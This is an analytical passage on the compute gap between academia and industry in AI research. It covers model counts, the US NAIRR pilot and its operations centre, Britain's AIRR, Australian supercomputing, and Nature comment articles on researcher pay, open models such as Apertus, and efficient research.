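Later counts show a greater imbalance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two and two from elsewhere. Its counts use a February 2026 snapshot of data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Allen and Taufer report that Epoch identified no notable academic models from 2024.

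Some of the criteria for a "notable" model favour companies. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model qualifies if it improves on the state of the art, is highly cited, has more than a million monthly users, has historical significance or cost more than $1 million to train. Few university models could meet the user or cost criteria. Epoch counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry, so a model listed under industry can still have academic contributors. Stanford HAI also cautions that the list is a curated selection, not a census. The exact split is therefore debatable, but no plausible change of definition would raise the academic count from one to anywhere near 87. Older figures from Besiroglu and colleagues, who selected models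 by compute, also show the decline.

Academics still write most of the research on foundation models. Hao and colleagues assigned each of 6,517 papers to its senior author's institution and counted 4,851 from academia and 1,425 from industry. The total includes 628 rejected or withdrawn ICLR submissions, and a joint paper with a senior academic author counts as academic even if a company supplied the GPUs. Neither is enough to overturn academia's lead of more than three to one.

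Academics write most of the papers but build almost none of the leading models because most of the papers do not involve building one. Only 13% focused on pre-training, while 49% studied how finished models behave or perform and 36% adapted existing ones. Models from Meta's Llama family, which researchers can download and modify, appeared most often. Studying or adapting existing models requires only a few GPUs, but it depends on what companies choose to release. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, according to Stanford HAI. More GPUs alone would not have let a university group reproduce those 80 models.

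## Public computing and Nature's comment articles, 2024 to 2026

The NAIRR pilot, which opened in January 2024, was the first large American test of whether shared public computing could narrow the compute gap. It mostly gave researchers time on machines the government had already paid for.

### How the NAIRR pilot worked

NSF led the pilot with ten other federal agencies, including NASA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. According to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, another 25 companies, non-profits and foundations took part, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024) reported that NSF planned to run the pilot for two years and expected to support 25 to 50 projects at the start. NSF hoped to support 400 eventually, according to IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project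 with industry backers*.

The agencies supplied time on supercomputers at universities and national laboratories, while the companies offered cloud computing, specialised AI chips, software and access to their models. Nvidia promised $30 million of technology over two years, including $24 million of computing. The cloud company Voltage Park was giving a million hours on H100s, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). At the speed the Brown University team estimated, that would train Pythia-1B about 1,300 times. Companies could also suspend their offers, and in September 2025 *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

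Researchers applied with a proposal of up to three pages describing their scientific goal, the computing and support they needed, and their team's experience. In roughly monthly rounds, at least two reviewers checked whether each project was feasible and its computing estimate was reasonable. A committee with a member from every provider then matched successful proposals to machines, and could change the amount of time or the machine. Applicants who wanted only government machines could keep their proposals hidden from the companies. Decisions took up to three months, and setting up access took another one to three weeks. By September 2025 the pilot also offered small start-up awards, decided within two weeks, so that researchers could test their code before asking for more.

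Successful applicants received computing but no money. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they needed existing funds for the research itself. The computing could still be substantial. Michael and Middelkoop showed applicants a sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another type of AI chip. A researcher with four GPUs, the typical number in the Brown survey, would need 17 months to use that many GPU-hours.

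### What the pilot awarded

The first call drew more than 150 proposals, and the pilot accepted 35, according to Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI*. Some of these teams studied the safety and security of language models. Others applied AI to practical problems, such as mapping permafrost damage or identifying farm pests (Dillon, 2024, *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center*). By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by NSF's count, twice the number hoped for, though that count doesn't measure how much computing each project received.

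In *The NAIRR Pilot*, CSET estimated that the pilot's machines in early 2024 had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s. Meta alone planned to buy 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, 70 times as many. The gap was even wider for NAIRR projects, which got only part of the machines' time because other scientists also used them. CSET estimated that these projects were allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. By its conversion rate, one H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 2.4 × 10²² operations, so the allocation equalled about 135 H100s running for a year.

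| Computing | H100s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| All the pilot's machines at full capacity, early 2024 | 5,000 |
| Time allocated to projects by mid-2024, spread over one year | 135 |
| Voltage Park's contribution, spread over one year | 114 |
| H100-class GPUs in the pilot's federally funded machines, September 2025 | 1,360 |
| H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 | 350,000 |

CSET left out 750,000 of the 3.3 million allocated hours because they had no designated machine, so the figure of 135 is somewhat low. Even so, one cloud company's gift was about as large as the pilot's early allocations.

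Most of the early capacity was also unsuitable for small groups, because 87.5% of it came from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Applicants for Summit had to propose work that needed at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs. The laboratory was due to retire it in October 2024. The H100s the pilot listed in 2025 were fewer but more useful to a group that wanted 8 or 64 modern GPUs for a few weeks. No university could train a frontier model with them, but many could run experiments that were impossible on their own machines.

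### Researchers' doubts about NAIRR

CSET had asked American AI researchers about a national computing resource in 2022, when it was only a proposal. Most said grant funding would be useful, and many also chose compute. In their interview with AIhub, Gelles and Kinoshita explained that respondents often preferred money because they could spend it as they saw fit, without bureaucracy. Respondents liked the idea of public computing but worried that it would be hard to access and technically complicated to use, and that the equipment would become obsolete.

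The pilot confirmed some of these worries. Summit was near the end of its life when the pilot began. Large research universities received a considerable share of the first awards. Brookings attributed this to a tight deadline that favoured institutions with staff ready to write proposals. The form was only three pages, but a wait of up to three months is long for a student with a conference deadline. Most importantly, the pilot did not offer the grants that most respondents had wanted.

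CSET also warned that large-scale public computing could widen inequalities in who uses compute. Researchers who already run big experiments know how to request and use more GPUs, while a college without technical staff may struggle to use even a free allocation. Brookings therefore proposed reserving time for smaller institutions and favoring projects that involved several universities. By 2026 the pilot had reached teams and educators in all 50 states, but that doesn't establish whether smaller institutions received a fair share of the time.

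### The operations centre of September 2026

The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported making it permanent. That September, NSF invited proposals for an operations centre in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offering one award of up to $35 million over up to five years. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. San Diego received the full $35 million, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

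The centre will coordinate the agencies and companies that supply computing, run a single national website for applications, and train and support users. It will also connect data, models and software to the service, consult researchers about how to improve it and gradually take over the pilot's work. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five years. Better training and support would address some of the doubts in the CSET survey.

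However, the centre will not supply any GPUs of its own. In its call, NSF ruled out spending the award on buying or running the machines that researchers use, or on competitions to choose new ones. The centre will have about $7 million a year, roughly a ninth of what the 2023 task force wanted for operations. That sum does not cover all operations, because separately funded teams still run parts of the pilot.

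NAIRR will therefore continue to depend on other federal programmes and on companies for computing. One large addition is Horizon, a supercomputer at the Texas centre. NVIDIA reported that it has 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, which are newer than the H100. Horizon will also run scientific simulations, so AI researchers will have to share it.

Government Executive noted that NSF had cancelled many grants from April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes and other AI topics. NAIRR applicants needed research money from elsewhere, so someone who lost a grant could qualify for thousands of GPU-hours on merit but be unable to pay the student who would use them.

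### Britain's expansion and Australia's shortage

Britain made a larger commitment to hardware. In January 2025 the government promised £1 billion to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). If the starting point is the roughly 6,000 chips planned for Isambard-AI and Dawn, the goal equals about 120,000 chips of the same kind, though fewer could be enough if they were newer. xAI's Colossus alone had more than 120,000 chips in early 2025.

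In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first stage by the consultants London Economics. Its main results appear in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The consultants called the speed of construction "remarkable" for public infrastructure. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and the vast majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two-fifths of users said AIRR had helped them create something new, such as a product or service.

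These results are encouraging, but they come from people who had obtained time on the machines, so they do not show how much good work went undone because researchers were refused time or never applied. The evaluators found that capacity had met demand during the period they studied, but that demand was already starting to approach capacity, particularly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, was giving start-ups time on the same machines. The hardware is also ageing. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

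In a second government-commissioned study, Technopolis forecast that British demand for AI computing would grow roughly thirtyfold, from between 33 and 40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is more than the planned expansion of AIRR, but the forecast includes companies that mostly use commercial clouds. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities met about 15% of current demand. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate of total demand, because 15% of 33 billion hours would keep more than 500,000 H100s busy all year, far more chips than Isambard-AI and Dawn have. The 15% may instead reflect responses to the Technopolis survey, which probably over-represented users of national machines. Technopolis also found that national facilities supplied just under a third of the computing that academics used, which is a more relevant figure for universities.

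Australian researchers faced a more immediate shortage. In October 2026 Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reported that AI research was adding to the load on the country's overstretched supercomputers, and that some academics were turning to private facilities that might not suit their work. An inquiry also heard that Setonix, the country's top supercomputer, might close if the government did not replace it, according to Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026). Supercomputers last only a few years, so governments have to keep funding new ones if they want academics to have continued access.

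### Sanders and Schneier on pay and public models

On 17 February 2026, *Nature* published *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, a comment article by Sanders and Schneier (2026) that focused more on people than on chips. They argued that universities should not respond to the loss of AI researchers to industry by copying companies' pay. They cited reports that Meta had offered one researcher $250 million over four years, and that companies had spent billions hiring start-ups' leading staff without buying the firms. They feared that science would lose both curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of companies' products because of such hiring.

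Their main evidence of a brain drain was a 2025 study based on nearly seven million papers. It estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as researchers ten years into theirs with average citations. This ratio compares two groups that differ in both career length and citations. It also doesn't show how many people left, since 100 times a very small probability can still be small.

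Sanders and Schneier argued that paying so much for individual stars is a poor way to advance science, because teams produce the most important work. They cited a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger collaborations had more impact. This correlation supports paying for good teams, but it does not show that a team would do equally well without its best member. Google DeepMind, one of Sanders and Schneier's examples of a strong institution, is a company laboratory with well-paid researchers and a great deal of compute.

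They recommended raising stipends for graduate students and salaries for postdoctoral researchers while limiting pay growth for senior academics. They also recommended that universities offer intellectual freedom and give credit for public work, such as maintaining free software or advising governments. As evidence that researchers value more than money, they cited a finding that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. This suggests that freedom to publish can make up for a moderate difference in pay, but not for a salary several times larger. Still, the CSET survey, in which talent ranked above compute, supports their emphasis on people.

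Their most relevant proposal for computing is that universities and public agencies should build AI as a public good. Their example is Apertus, a free language model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers released its parameters and code and opened up its training data and development process. They used only data whose licences allowed it, and they included local European languages. They aimed for trustworthy use in industry and public administration rather than competition with the most advanced company models.

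A model like Apertus is valuable for independent research because when it gives a false or biased answer, researchers can search its training data for the cause. Another group with enough computing power could then test that explanation by retraining a small version of the model with one change. These studies are difficult or impossible with most leading company models because their developers keep the training data and code private.

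But an open model cannot replace a frontier system in every study. Some abilities and failures may appear only in larger models, or may result from a company's private training methods and the tools it attaches to a model. A researcher who finds that Apertus resists a certain kind of manipulation cannot assume that a far more capable model will too. Testing this requires access to the company's model, and the NAIRR pilot offered some through services from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers can test a model's behaviour by sending it questions, but they cannot examine its parameters or training data that way. Neither Apertus nor more public GPUs would give them that access, which companies would have to grant or governments require.

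Apertus also required a national supercomputing centre. Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can build a language model together, but not that good institutions can make up for a lack of compute. A university in a country without such a centre could offer the same salaries and hold the same values and still be unable to train a comparable model.

### More computing or research that needs less

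On 11 August 2026, *Nature* published another comment article, "Why scientists should lead the shift away from AI mega data centres". Such a shift would favour research that needs less computing, which is a different remedy from NAIRR and AIRR.

This approach has good precedents. Gelles and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers reproduced company laboratories' work at lower cost or with smaller models, and the Puro-2B project at Tsinghua later trained a small model for a few thousand dollars of computing. In 2022, many of the CSET survey's respondents also expected progress to depend less on computing. Of all respondents, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress over the previous decade, and 31% that better algorithms had. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for compute and 53% for algorithms.

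A group can begin efficient research at once, without waiting for an allocation or a new supercomputer. This approach works best for questions that researchers can answer with a small model, such as whether one training method beats another under the same conditions. It is less useful for studying behaviour that appears only in large models. A cheap reproduction also usually comes after a company has paid for the original discovery.

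Shared computers allow bigger experiments, but they are expensive, wear out and have to serve many users. Some research on efficiency also requires them, because a method that saves time on a model with 100 million parameters may fail on one with 10 billion and has to be tested at the larger size. Efficiency also helps researchers get more training from a public allocation. With the average gain that the Brown team found from the best software settings, 50,000 public GPU-hours could do as much training as 115,000 hours with median settings.
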